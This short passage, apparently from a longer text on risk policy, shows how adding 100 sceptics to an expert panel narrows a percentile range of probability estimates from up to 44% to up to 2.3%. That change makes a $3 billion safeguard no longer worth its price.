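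The rule used to set the range can therefore determine the policy. Before the 100 sceptics join the panel, the percentile range extends up to 44%, and whether a $3 billion safeguard is worth its price depends on which probability is right. After they join, the range extends only to 2.3%. At that probability the safeguard is worth $2.3 billion, so it is not worth its price at any probability in the range.
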